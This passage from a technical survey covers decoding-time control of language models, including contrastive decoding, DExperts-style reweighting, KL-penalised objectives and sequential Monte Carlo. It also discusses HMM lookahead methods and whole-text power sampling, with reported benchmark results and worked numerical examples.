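P̃(i) ∝ P_E(i) · ( P_E(i) / P_A(i) )^α

As α grows without limit, the ranking of tokens that pass the threshold comes to depend only on the ratio, which gives the original contrastive objective. Suppose a repeated word has a probability of 0.40 under the expert and 0.60 under the amateur, a ratio of 0.67, while a new fact has 0.10 and 0.02, a ratio of 5. Under the expert alone, the repeated word is 4 times as likely as the new fact. At α = 0.5 the repeated word still scores about 1.5 times as high, but at α = 1 the new fact scores about 1.9 times as high as the repeated word.

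An expert and amateur from the same model family are trained on much the same text, so they differ mainly in size, unlike GPT-2 and its toxic anti-expert.

Li and colleagues weakened the amateur further by giving it only the prompt's last token and the text generated so far, an idea borrowed from the mutual-information objective for dialogue. In the GPT-2 experiments, they also set the amateur's temperature to 0.5, which gives its logits twice the weight of the expert's.

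### Results on news, Wikipedia and stories

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, had introduced one of the main measures used in these experiments. MAUVE compares a collection of machine texts with a collection of human ones and penalises two kinds of error. A system may produce text that people would hardly ever write, such as endless repetition, or it may fail to produce much of what people do write. If P is the distribution of human text and Q that of machine text, two divergences measure these errors:

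KL(Q‖P) = Σₓ Q(x) log( Q(x) / P(x) )

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The first divergence is large when the system often produces text that people rarely write, and the second is large when it rarely produces text that people often write. Either becomes infinite if one distribution gives zero probability to a text that the other can produce, which is common with truncation. MAUVE therefore compares P and Q with a mixture, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. Varying λ between 0 and 1 traces a curve of the trade-off between the two errors, and the score is the area under this curve after rescaling. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical.

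Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so a program uses GPT-2 Large to turn each text into a list of numbers. It then groups similar texts into clusters and compares how many human and machine texts fall into each. MAUVE therefore rates a whole collection and cannot show whether any particular text suits its prompt.

Li and colleagues used the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories as prompts and generated 256 tokens after each. They measured diversity by multiplying the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences, and coherence by the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the continuation. The amateurs were the smallest GPT-2 and a 125-million-parameter OPT. The table gives the results on Wikipedia prompts. Typical sampling, one of the comparison methods, keeps tokens whose surprisal (negative log probability) is close to the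 average under the model's predicted probabilities.

| Method | GPT-2 XL: diversity | MAUVE | Coherence | OPT-13B: diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely text | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Typical sampling | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
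| Contrastive decoding | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The paper's main table appears to list the OPT-13B scores of the three sampling methods under the wrong names, so the figures above follow its appendix. Contrastive decoding also had the best MAUVE and coherence scores on news and stories. Its diversity was close to that of sampling except in stories generated by GPT-2 XL, where it scored 0.83 and nucleus sampling scored 0.94.

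Human judges also preferred contrastive decoding for coherence. Averaged over the three kinds of text and both models, they chose it 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling and 6.4 times as often as typical sampling. Its advantage in fluency was smaller, at 1.4 and 3.5 times. For stories by GPT-2 XL, judges found nucleus sampling more fluent, by 49% to 40%.

Contrastive decoding produced more coherent text, but the text could still be inaccurate. Given the opening of an article about a 1991 Sonic the Hedgehog game, nucleus sampling produced text that drifted into an email and then into remarks about a singer. The text from contrastive decoding stayed on the game throughout, but it wrongly called the game a successor to one released in 1994.

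Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, soon cast doubt on MAUVE. They compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which uses a single model and penalises tokens whose internal representations resemble those of earlier tokens. On Wikipedia prompts, contrastive search scored 0.78 on MAUVE and contrastive decoding scored 0.91. But four graders, asked which text a person was more likely to have written, chose contrastive search 65% of the time and contrastive decoding 33%. The results for news and stories were similar.

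Su had helped invent contrastive search, and the test used only 150 prompts, but the margins were large. The graders were also judging resemblance to human writing, which is what MAUVE is meant to measure. Su and Xu recommended considering diversity and coherence together. However, they measured coherence by the probability another language model assigned to the text, and greedy decoding's repetitive output scored best on that measure.

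### What each part contributes

Scoring existing texts shows what the contrastive objective rewards. On Wikipedia prompts, the expert's average log-probability per token was −0.79 for repetitive output, −2.93 for sampled output and −3.20 for human text, so maximising probability favours repetition. The average log-ratios were 0.21, 0.59 and 0.62 respectively, so the contrastive objective ranks human text first. Sampled text scores almost as high, which suggests that the objective detects repetition much better than drift.

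Li and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time, with GPT-2 XL as the expert. These are the results for Wikipedia prompts:

| Version | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| No threshold | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Sampling instead of beam search | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Amateur receives the whole prompt | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Without the threshold, the output is gibberish, so it almost never repeats itself. Sampling from the scores produced reasonable text, but searching for the highest total score produced better text. Judges preferred the text produced by search for coherence by 54% to 42%.

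The last row complicates the explanation based on model size. Contrastive decoding raised coherence by 0.12 over nucleus sampling's 0.57, but 0.09 of that gain disappeared when the amateur received the whole prompt. Most of the measured gain therefore came from withholding the prompt from the amateur. The same holds for news and stories, where the share was about 60 to 70%. Human judges, however, preferred the full version by only 42% to 40%. The automatic measure may simply reward continuations that stay close to the prompt's subject and wording.

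Text quality was highest with the largest expert and the smallest amateur. Using the same model for both gave highly repetitive text, and an amateur larger than the expert gave poor results.

But an amateur can be too weak. Using a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, lowered MAUVE to 0.73. Li and colleagues explained that such a crude model makes too many mistakes of its own to reveal the expert's. They also trained an amateur to imitate the repetitive text that the expert produces with beam search. With this amateur, diversity was 0.92 and MAUVE was 0.90 on Wikipedia prompts, about as good as with the ordinary small model. The amateur evidently has to exaggerate the expert's faults, and a small model from the same family is a convenient way to get an amateur that does.

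This also explains why the method failed at summarisation. With a small summarisation model as the amateur, its summaries overlapped less with human-written ones than summaries from ordinary beam search did. The most likely summaries under both models are already good, so the subtraction penalised good summaries along with bad ones.

### Extrapolating towards a larger model

If a large model writes better text than a small one, subtracting the small model's logits may extrapolate that improvement beyond the largest model available. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this idea by assuming that each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size. Under that assumption, the logits from two models are enough to calculate the logit for a model of any size.

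Let z_E and z_A be a token's logits under the expert and amateur, and s_E and s_A the models' sizes. Moving past the expert by α times the distance between the two models gives

z_H = z_E + α(z_E − z_A)

which is contrastive decoding with control strength α. The size of the hypothetical model follows from taking the same step along the other axis:

log s_H = log s_E + α(log s_E − log s_A)

s_H = s_E · (s_E / s_A)^α

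With an expert of 65 billion parameters and an amateur of 1.5 billion, the hypothetical model would have about 430 billion parameters at α = 0.5 and about 2.8 trillion at α = 1. Under the formula, a small amateur may help because a wider gap in size extends the extrapolation and bases it on a longer stretch of the line.

Chang and colleagues state the theorem in terms of the amateur's temperature T, which corresponds to 1 + 1/α, and require T to be above 1. Every positive α meets this condition, but the original experiments did not. The OPT experiments used T = 1, which implies an infinitely large model, and the GPT-2 experiments used T = 0.5, which does not correspond to any model size.

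Linear extrapolation from the amateur's logits through the expert's works poorly for tokens that both models already predict well. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a question whose obvious answer is "Bees". Both models assign that answer a high probability, but only the expert assigns much probability to "Invertebrates". Suppose "Bees" has a logit of 7 under the amateur and 8 under the expert, while "Invertebrates" has 1 and 6. Under the expert, "Bees" is about 7 times as likely as "Invertebrates". At α = 1, the extrapolated logits are 9 and 11, which makes "Invertebrates" about 7 times as likely as "Bees". The plausibility threshold does not exclude "Invertebrates", because its probability under the expert is 0.135 times that of "Bees", just above the limit of 0.1.

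This problem is called "obvious blindness", and a test on science questions provides evidence for it. Contrastive decoding lowered the perplexity of the correct answer from 8.13 to 7.74 for Pythia 6.9B, an openly released base model, when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also contained the relevant facts, which made the answer easier to predict, contrastive decoding lowered perplexity only from 5.70 to 5.69.

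As a remedy, Chang and colleagues used models of intermediate sizes to fit a curve to each token's probability. The curve levels off as model size increases, so a likely token can stay likely. Running the whole family of models for every token would be slow, so they tuned the amateur until the usual subtraction approximated the curve's limit. When the prompt included the facts, this lowered perplexity to 5.02, about three-quarters of the way to Pythia 12B's 4.78. When the prompt contained only the question, the method did no better than ordinary contrastive decoding.

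Other results are harder to explain by extrapolation alone. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, contrastive decoding lowered the perplexity of Pythia 6.9B from 8.38 to 6.18. Using Pythia 12B instead, a model nearly twice the size, lowered it only to 8.14, about a ninth of the improvement. With contrastive decoding, accuracy rose much less than perplexity fell, from 65.8% to 67.1%, so the subtraction probably also corrected how the model spread its probability over reasonable answers.

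The extrapolation account implies that the two models should be trained on the same text, because otherwise the subtraction also reverses any bias specific to the amateur's training data. In practice, a mismatch does not always do much harm. Li and colleagues got a MAUVE score of 0.93 with GPT-J as the expert and GPT-2 Small as the amateur, although the two models come from different organisations.

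### Reasoning and factual recall

O'Brien and Lewis tested whether contrastive decoding could improve the accuracy of answers as well as the quality of prose. They used LLaMA models without instruction tuning, a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur model and prompts with eight worked examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with greedy decoding.

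| Expert | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.7 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 17.0 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| 30 billion | 35.2 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| 65 billion | 51.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.6 |

A moderate control strength helped every expert, but α = 1 made the largest one worse than it was without subtraction. The best strength was lower for the largest expert, which has the widest gap to the amateur. Since s_H grows with that gap, the same α extrapolates further. For the 65-billion-parameter model, the subtraction added about 3% to the computation.

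Without examples that showed the model how to write out its reasoning, contrastive decoding gave no consistent improvement. On MATH, a much harder set of problems, the 65-billion-parameter model's score fell from 10.6% to 10.3%. O'Brien and Lewis suggested that the method amplifies what the expert has learned better than the amateur, so it cannot help with problems far beyond the expert's ability. Using a 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered the GSM8K score, perhaps because that amateur had already learned much of what the expert used to solve the problems.

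They examined the solutions to find where the gains came from. Contrastive decoding copied fewer words from the question than ordinary decoding did, in solutions of about the same length. In a sample of 100 problems, its solutions had slightly fewer missing steps and slightly fewer misunderstandings of the question, but more arithmetic errors (8 instead of 4). These differences are too small to show what improved. In a separate test of arithmetic alone, contrastive decoding did slightly worse than ordinary decoding.

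Factual recall also suffered, with accuracy falling from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA. This counts against a simple reading of the extrapolation account. Larger models generally recall more facts, so an accurate prediction of a larger model's output should have raised these scores. Obvious blindness may be part of the reason, since an easy factual question often has one answer that both models favour.

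Results on everyday reasoning varied with the task. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most sensible ending for a passage, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.0% at α = 1. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 66.4% to 62.8% for the 30-billion-parameter model and hardly changed for the 65-billion-parameter model.

### Several amateurs

A single amateur may not share all of the expert's faults. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela, 2025) therefore subtracted the average log-probability of several amateurs, or penalised tokens that many of them ranked highly. On news prompts, using three amateurs instead of the original method raised diversity from 0.65 to 0.69, coherence from 0.52 to 0.57 and MAUVE from 0.91 to 0.92. Judges found the text more coherent than the original method's 58% of the time, but no more fluent. Running time rose by 71 to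 84%.

The third amateur added less than the second, and Sen and colleagues reported little benefit from adding more. But their version of the original method scored far below the diversity of 0.92 and coherence of 0.69 that Li and colleagues had measured on the same kind of prompts with GPT-2 XL, possibly because Sen and colleagues gave the amateur a weight of only 0.1. The 2022 paper used that value for the plausibility threshold, α, and as the amateur's weight it would leave little contrast. Adding amateurs may therefore not bring the same gains over a properly tuned version with one amateur.

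They also replaced one of the three amateurs with a model tuned on informal text. On Wikipedia prompts, this raised a classifier's formality score from 0.74 to 0.81, with little change in the other measures. An amateur chosen for its style is an anti-expert in the DExperts sense, so it must be trained on examples of the unwanted style.

### Images and sound

Researchers later applied contrastive decoding to models that answer questions about images, because these models often describe objects that are not there. The expert and amateur are the same model, but the amateur receives a degraded input, such as an image with added noise. This is supposed to make its predictions depend on patterns learned in training rather than on the picture. Subtracting its logits should then remove the influence of those patterns.

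In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found that the reported improvements had other causes. The usual benchmark asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer is "yes" half the time. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" to only 39.2% of one set of questions. Subtracting the noisy-image logits raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a set where the model already said "yes" too often, the subtraction raised the share of "yes" answers from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

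The noise made the model answer "no" more often, so subtracting the resulting logits pushed answers towards "yes" whatever the image contained. Yin and colleagues reproduced the gain by changing every close decision to "yes", which raised accuracy on the first set to 89.6%.

The plausibility threshold also raised scores in some earlier tests that compared contrastive decoding with ordinary sampling. In one example, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. The threshold removes "yes" because its probability is just under a tenth of that of "no", so the program always gives the right answer. On the hardest set of questions, the threshold alone raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%, and the full method reached 76.4%. On an easier set, the threshold alone accounted for 1.6 of the 2.8 points gained.

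*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the criticism to full descriptions of images. With ordinary sampling, 57.4% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. The noisy-image contrast left this at 57.2%, the threshold alone lowered it to 53.4%, and greedy decoding lowered it to 50.0%. When Bendre and colleagues kept the threshold but replaced the contrast with random numbers, the figure was 51.4%, so the contrast evidently carried no useful information about which objects were in the image.

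The threshold cannot explain the earlier gains on text in the same way, because making sampling more like greedy decoding would have made open-ended prose worse. The most likely text had a MAUVE of only 0.05 on Wikipedia prompts. On GSM8K, O'Brien and Lewis already used greedy decoding as their baseline. Adding the threshold without a contrast would not have changed the output, because the expert's top token always passes the threshold.

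In models that answer questions about sound, the effect of contrastive decoding depends on the errors a model makes. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of building the amateur with greedy decoding. The best two removed the recording from the amateur's input or added noise to it. On a test of recognising animals, emotions, speakers' gender and languages, removing the recording raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni from 69.6% to 82.7%, but that of DeSTA2.5-Audio only from 75.0% to 76.1%. On a harder test, it lowered the accuracy of Audio Flamingo 3 from 75.0% to 73.9%.

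Qwen2.5-Omni often replied that it could not hear any recording, or said that it was guessing. The two best contrasts corrected 41% of the errors in which it reported hearing nothing and 34% of the admitted guesses, but only about 20% of the wrong answers that it stated confidently or supported with reasons. Without a clear recording, the amateur tended to begin its replies with words such as "Hmm" and "Sorry", so the subtraction mainly discouraged hesitant openings. Nearly all of Audio Flamingo 3's errors were confident assertions, so few were of the kinds that the contrast corrected most often.

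## What distribution these methods aim at and where token-by-token sampling misses it

GeDi, FUDGE, DExperts and the general form of contrastive decoding all multiply the base model's probabilities by a factor and rescale them. The rescaled product also solves a standard reinforcement learning problem, in which a penalty keeps a tuned model close to the original. But that solution applies to whole texts, while these methods choose one token at a time, which can produce a different distribution.

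### Reward minus a penalty for leaving the base model

Suppose a reward function gives every text x a score r(x), for instance a high score for politeness. A model trained only to maximise its average score would end up producing the single best-scoring text every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that even a flawless reward function would cause it. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for departing from the base model P. They measure the departure of the tuned model Q by the KL divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over Q's texts, which also underlies MAUVE. Training then aims to maximise

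J(Q) = Σₓ Q(x) r(x) − β · KL(Q‖P)

where β is the weight of the penalty. The best possible Q is

Q*(x) = P(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of P(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all texts. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x) = β log(Q*(x)/P(x)) + β log Z, and substitute it into J:

J(Q) = β log Z − β · KL(Q‖Q*)

The first term does not depend on Q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so J is highest when Q equals Q*.

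Korbak and colleagues interpret this solution as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. If r(x) is the log-probability that x is inoffensive and β = 1, then Q* is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. GeDi and FUDGE start from the same target. So tuning with a KL penalty and steering during generation are two ways to approximate the same distribution, and either can fail because the target is wrong or the approximation is poor. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

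For a single next token, the DExperts formula is exactly this solution. When r is the log-ratio log(P⁺/P⁻), P · (P⁺/P⁻)^α equals P · exp(α · r). So α = 1/β, and doubling the control strength α halves the penalty β for moving away from the base model. The table sets β to 0.5 and uses the earlier four-token example, where the expert-to-anti-expert ratios of tokens A to D were 0.5, 2, 2 and 1.

| Distribution | Average log-ratio | KL from base model | J |
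|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |
| DExperts, α = 1 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, α = 2 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Always token B | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0.09 |

Always choosing B gives the highest reward, but the penalty cancels most of it. The best trade-off is at α = 2, as the formula predicts.

Writing out the log-ratio shows that, for one token, DExperts minimises

KL(Q‖P) + α · KL(Q‖P⁺) − α · KL(Q‖P⁻)

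DExperts aims for a distribution close to the base model and the expert and far from the anti-expert. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result, but only for combinations with positive weights. Multiplying models minimises the weighted sum of the divergences from the combined distribution Q to each model Pₖ, KL(Q‖Pₖ), while averaging them minimises the weighted sum of KL(Pₖ‖Q). The first sum is infinite if Q gives positive probability to anything that one of the models gives zero, so a single model can rule out a token in a product but not in an average.

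### How far reweighting can reach

The same property means that if P gives a token zero probability, no reward, however large, can make that probability positive, because any Q that allows the token has an infinite penalty. In practice, such zeros come from truncation.

For the tokens that remain, the correction has to overcome the base model's preference. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.60 and another 0.10, and let R₁ and R₂ be their expert-to-anti-expert ratios. The second token overtakes the first only if

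(R₂ / R₁)^α > 0.60 / 0.10 = 6

R₂ must be more than about 2.45 times R₁ at α = 2, and more than about 1.75 times R₁ at α = 3.2, the value used for sentiment. These thresholds are modest. A token with a probability of 0.0001 would need a ratio about 77 times R₁ at α = 2, and truncation would usually have removed it already.

Combining logits can give the base model an ability it lacks only if the guides have that ability. If the base model gives the correct next step of a calculation a probability of 0.0001, only guides that strongly favour that step can make it likely. Small models tuned on comments or film reviews do not have this ability. Contrastive decoding is even less able to add it, because its amateur is weaker than the model it corrects. This is consistent with its failure on the hard MATH problems.

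Over a whole text, however, small shifts accumulate. If a text has 100 independent choices between a wanted and an unwanted kind of token, and the base model picks the wanted kind 40% of the time, a relative ratio of only 1.5 at α = 2 raises this to 60%. The base model would make at least 60 wanted choices in about 1 text in 24,000, while the steered model would do so in more than half of its texts. FUDGE's couplet task is a real example. GPT-2 Medium completed none of the 154 couplets correctly, while FUDGE completed 44% using only tokens from the base model's top 200. Steering can therefore produce a text that the base model would almost never write, as long as each token is reasonably likely given the ones before it and the guide favours the right tokens.

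### Rescaling once per text or at every token

Applied to whole texts, the DExperts target is P(x) · (P⁺(x)/P⁻(x))^α, rescaled once so that the probabilities of all texts sum to one. This is global normalisation. DExperts instead rescales at every token, which is local normalisation. If Zₜ is the sum it divides by at step t, a text of T tokens ends up with the probability

P(x) · (P⁺(x)/P⁻(x))^α / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

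The numerator is the same as in the global version, but the denominator, the product of the Zₜ, varies from text to text because each Zₜ depends on the preceding tokens. The two distributions agree only if this product is the same for every text. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this argument to prove that sharpening every next-token distribution with temperature is not the same as sharpening the distribution over texts.

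Zₜ increases with the probability that the base model gives to tokens the guides favour. Dividing by Zₜ discards this information, so an opening with few good continuations keeps too much probability.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three-bit sequences. The base model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, and the finished sequence must contain exactly one 1. The valid sequences 100, 010 and 001 are equally likely under the base model, so each should have probability 1/3.

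Now suppose a sampler generates one bit at a time and blocks any bit that would make a valid sequence impossible. The first bit can be 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2. After a 1, the remaining bits must be 00, so 100 has probability 1/2. After a 0, the sampler is equally likely to produce 010 or 001, so each has probability 1/4. Every generated sequence is valid, but 100 is twice as likely as either of the others.

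A perfect predictor of whether the finished text will be valid would remove the error. Half of the base model's continuations are valid after a first 0, and a quarter are valid after a first 1. Multiplying the equal base probabilities by 1/2 and 1/4 and rescaling gives a first 0 probability 2/3 and a first 1 probability 1/3. The two options after a first 0 are equally likely to lead to a valid sequence, so they split the 2/3 evenly, and all three valid sequences have probability 1/3.

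In general, token-by-token sampling can match the target distribution exactly. Let h be the average of the final factor exp(r/β) over the base model's possible continuations of the text so far, weighted by probability. If each candidate token's probability is multiplied by h after the token and divided by h before it, the results already sum to one, because the average of h over the possible next tokens is its current value. Over a whole text the intermediate values of h cancel, leaving P(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z. FUDGE trains a classifier to estimate h for an attribute, but computing h exactly would require summing over every possible continuation.

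Using the log-ratio of expert to anti-expert probabilities for the current token does not remove the error, even if both guides are perfect. Suppose the expert has learned the three valid sequences and the anti-expert the five invalid ones. The expert gives a first 0 a probability of 2/3 and the anti-expert gives it 2/5, a ratio of 5/3. For a first 1, the probabilities are 1/3 and 3/5, a ratio of 5/9. At α = 1, this makes 0 three times as likely as 1, when it should be twice as likely. The ratio measures how a token changes the odds of a valid sequence, which are 1 to 1 after a 0 and 1 to 3 after a 1, but exact sampling needs the corresponding probabilities, 1/2 and 1/4.

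| Method | 100 | 010 | 001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global target | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blocking invalid bits | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Perfect prediction of the finished text | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Log-ratio, α = 1 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Log-ratio, α = 2 | 1/10 | 9/20 | 9/20 |

Chan and colleagues found a similar distortion in GPT-2. They multiplied its predictions after "My favorite physicist is" by its predictions after "My favorite author is", hoping to get people who were both. Normalising the product at each token gave too much probability to completions such as "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." The word "a" is likely after both prompts, but few of its continuations are, and normalising removes the resulting drop in probability.

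Across 200 completions, the probabilities from the globally normalised version had a correlation of 0.958 with those GPT-2 assigned after "My favorite physicist and author is", compared with 0.090 for the locally normalised version. The test used a single pair of prompts, and a search guided by the local scores had chosen the completions, but the gap is very large.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

The simplest exact method for enforcing a strict rule is to generate texts from the base model and reject those that break the rule. For the three-bit rule, this takes 8/3 attempts on average because three of the eight sequences are valid. It would be impractically slow for couplets that GPT-2 Medium failed to complete 154 times in a row.

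*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) corrects the error during generation. The program keeps several partial texts, called particles, and extends each by a token sampled with local normalisation. It then multiplies each particle's weight by Zₜ, the sum that the normalisation divided by, and draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. This duplicates promising texts and drops poor ones.

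In the three-bit example, about half the particles start with 1. After a 1, only half of the base model's probability for the second bit is allowed, so these particles get a weight of 1/2, while those that start with 0 keep a weight of 1. After the redraw, about a third of the particles start with 1, which is the correct proportion.

The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing a partly written program. Loula and colleagues tested the method with 10 particles on versions of Llama 3, using an instruction-tuned version for database queries. The table gives accuracy for database queries and formal descriptions of planning goals, and a drug-likeness score for molecules.

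| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.531 |
| Grammar enforced at each token | 0.086 | 0.189 | 0.559 |
| Grammar, weights corrected at the end | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.597 |
| Grammar, weights corrected, particles redrawn | 0.401 | 0.205 | 0.596 |
| The same with slower checks | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.620 |

Correcting the weights only at the end brought small gains on two tasks and none on the third. Resampling particles during generation produced the main improvement for planning goals, and the slower checks did so for molecules. Loula and colleagues suggested that local normalisation may distort these formal languages less than it distorts ordinary prose.

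Ten particles take roughly ten times the model computation of a single text, although a graphics processor can run them in parallel. The slower checks added up to about 30 milliseconds per token. Accuracy on planning goals rose from 0.319 with 5 particles to 0.611 with 50, but more particles made almost no difference for database queries.

Without redrawing, the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that proposes the texts. In the example of 100 small shifts, the target's divergence from the base model is about 8.1, so correcting unsteered texts afterwards would take on the order of exp(8.1) ≈ 3,300 samples. Sampling with the guides first and then correcting the weights should take far fewer.

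Chan and colleagues applied the same technique to products of language models. Their version works on bytes instead of tokens, so it can combine models that split text into tokens differently. Products consistently beat averages in their tests, and more particles sometimes improved the results.

### Looking ahead with a hidden Markov model

Better proposals reduce the number of particles needed, and a good enough estimate of h can make particles unnecessary. Recent methods estimate h with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler language model that moves between a fixed number of hidden states and generates each token based only on the current state. Its probabilities for the current state contain everything it uses from the earlier text, so a program can sum over all possible continuations by working backwards from the end, one position at a time.

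Dang and colleagues used this for rules that a program can check by reading a text once with limited memory. The three-bit rule is one of these, since the program only has to remember whether it has read no 1s, one 1 or more than one. Their first method blocks every token that cannot lead to a valid text within the length limit. It guarantees valid output and takes 1.10 times as long as unconstrained generation, but it would still produce 100 too often because it ignores how likely the valid continuations are.

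Their second method estimates those likelihoods with a hidden Markov model trained on the language model's own output. With 16 particles, it got 71.6% of function calls right on an instruction-tuned Llama model, compared with 69.7% for blocking tokens that are immediately invalid. Preparation took two to five hours on one graphics processor, and generation took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long as without constraints, depending on the number of hidden states. With a single particle, the method did worse than simple blocking on database queries (56.2% against 59.8%), so its estimates still needed the correction.

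TRACE, the method of Weng and colleagues, extends the idea to attributes such as toxicity, which no simple rule can define. Its classifier gives each token v a fixed weight w(v) between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of all the tokens in a text. This ignores context, but it lets the program calculate the expected score of the finished text under the hidden Markov model. Apart from a constant, each candidate's probability becomes

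P(v | x) · w(v) · (expected product of the weights of all later tokens)

The first two factors amount to vocabulary shifting, and the third adds the lookahead.

On GPT-2 Large, TRACE lowered the toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.026, and perplexity rose from 25.6 to 27.5. Sharpening the estimate during generation, much as GeDi does with its exponent, lowered the toxicity probability to 0.016 and raised perplexity to 29.8. These figures can't be compared with the 2021 results for DExperts, where the unsteered model had a toxicity probability of 0.520.

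The test favoured TRACE because Weng and colleagues fitted its token weights to scores from Perspective API, which also graded the output. As a separate check, GPT-4o-mini rated output from Gemma 2B, a newer model. TRACE raised the non-toxicity rating from 4.39 to 4.69 out of 5 and left fluency and diversity almost unchanged.

TRACE adds about 10% to generation time. Training the hidden Markov model took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, 18 of them spent generating 10 million sample texts from GPT-2. After that, a new attribute needs at most about 10 seconds of training. TRACE can also combine attributes by multiplying their weights. A version steered towards political content and away from toxicity raised average political relevance from 0.169 to 0.344, with a toxicity probability of 0.027.

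A hidden Markov model is limited by how little of the earlier text it retains. With 4,096 hidden states, at most 12 bits of information about that text can affect its predictions. Yidou-Weng and colleagues found that its predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one" were almost identical. Their method, LTLA, uses GPT-2's internal representation of the text to estimate the current hidden state. The 12-bit limit still applies, but the information it keeps is more relevant.

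LTLA lowered the toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.015, barely better than the sharpened TRACE's 0.016, and took 14% longer than GPT-2 alone. The improvement was clearer for sentences that had to include given keywords, where the BLEU score for overlap with human-written sentences rose from 0.290 to 0.321. Accurate lookahead probably matters more there because the sentence has to leave room for keywords that have not yet appeared, while a list of token weights may already prevent most toxic continuations.

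### Whole-text sampling on competition mathematics

Sampling correctly from the target distribution helps only if that distribution favours the right texts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposes a target built from the base model alone, by raising each text's probability to a power and rescaling over all possible texts. The reward is then the text's log-probability under the base model.

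Squaring the probabilities of whole texts differs from squaring next-token probabilities, which is the same as setting the temperature to 0.5. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.4 and only one possible continuation, while token B has a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations. Squaring the whole-text probabilities gives 0.16 for A's text and 0.0036 for each of B's, so after renormalising, A begins 82% of the texts. At a temperature of 0.5, A begins only 31%. Karan and Du argue that favouring a few highly probable paths is valuable for reasoning.

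*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests the method with a power of 4 on Qwen3-4B-Base, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The program built each answer in 16 blocks and refined each block with 10 rounds of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which proposes changes to the text and accepts or rejects them according to the text's probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

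| Problems | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Whole-text power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The more compute-intensive method did no better than greedy decoding, which needs a single pass. It also produced more answers that ended in repetition (13.1% versus 6.7%) and more that never reached a result (22.4% versus 12.2%).

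Yet the base model could solve more of these problems than its average score suggests. Across 16 ordinary samples per problem, only 10% of the answers were correct, but 30% of the 120 problems had at least one correct answer. A perfect checker could therefore have tripled the score by choosing among these answers. Concentrating on the model's most probable texts could not have done so, because its probabilities did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

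## What the toxicity scores measured and what detoxification cost

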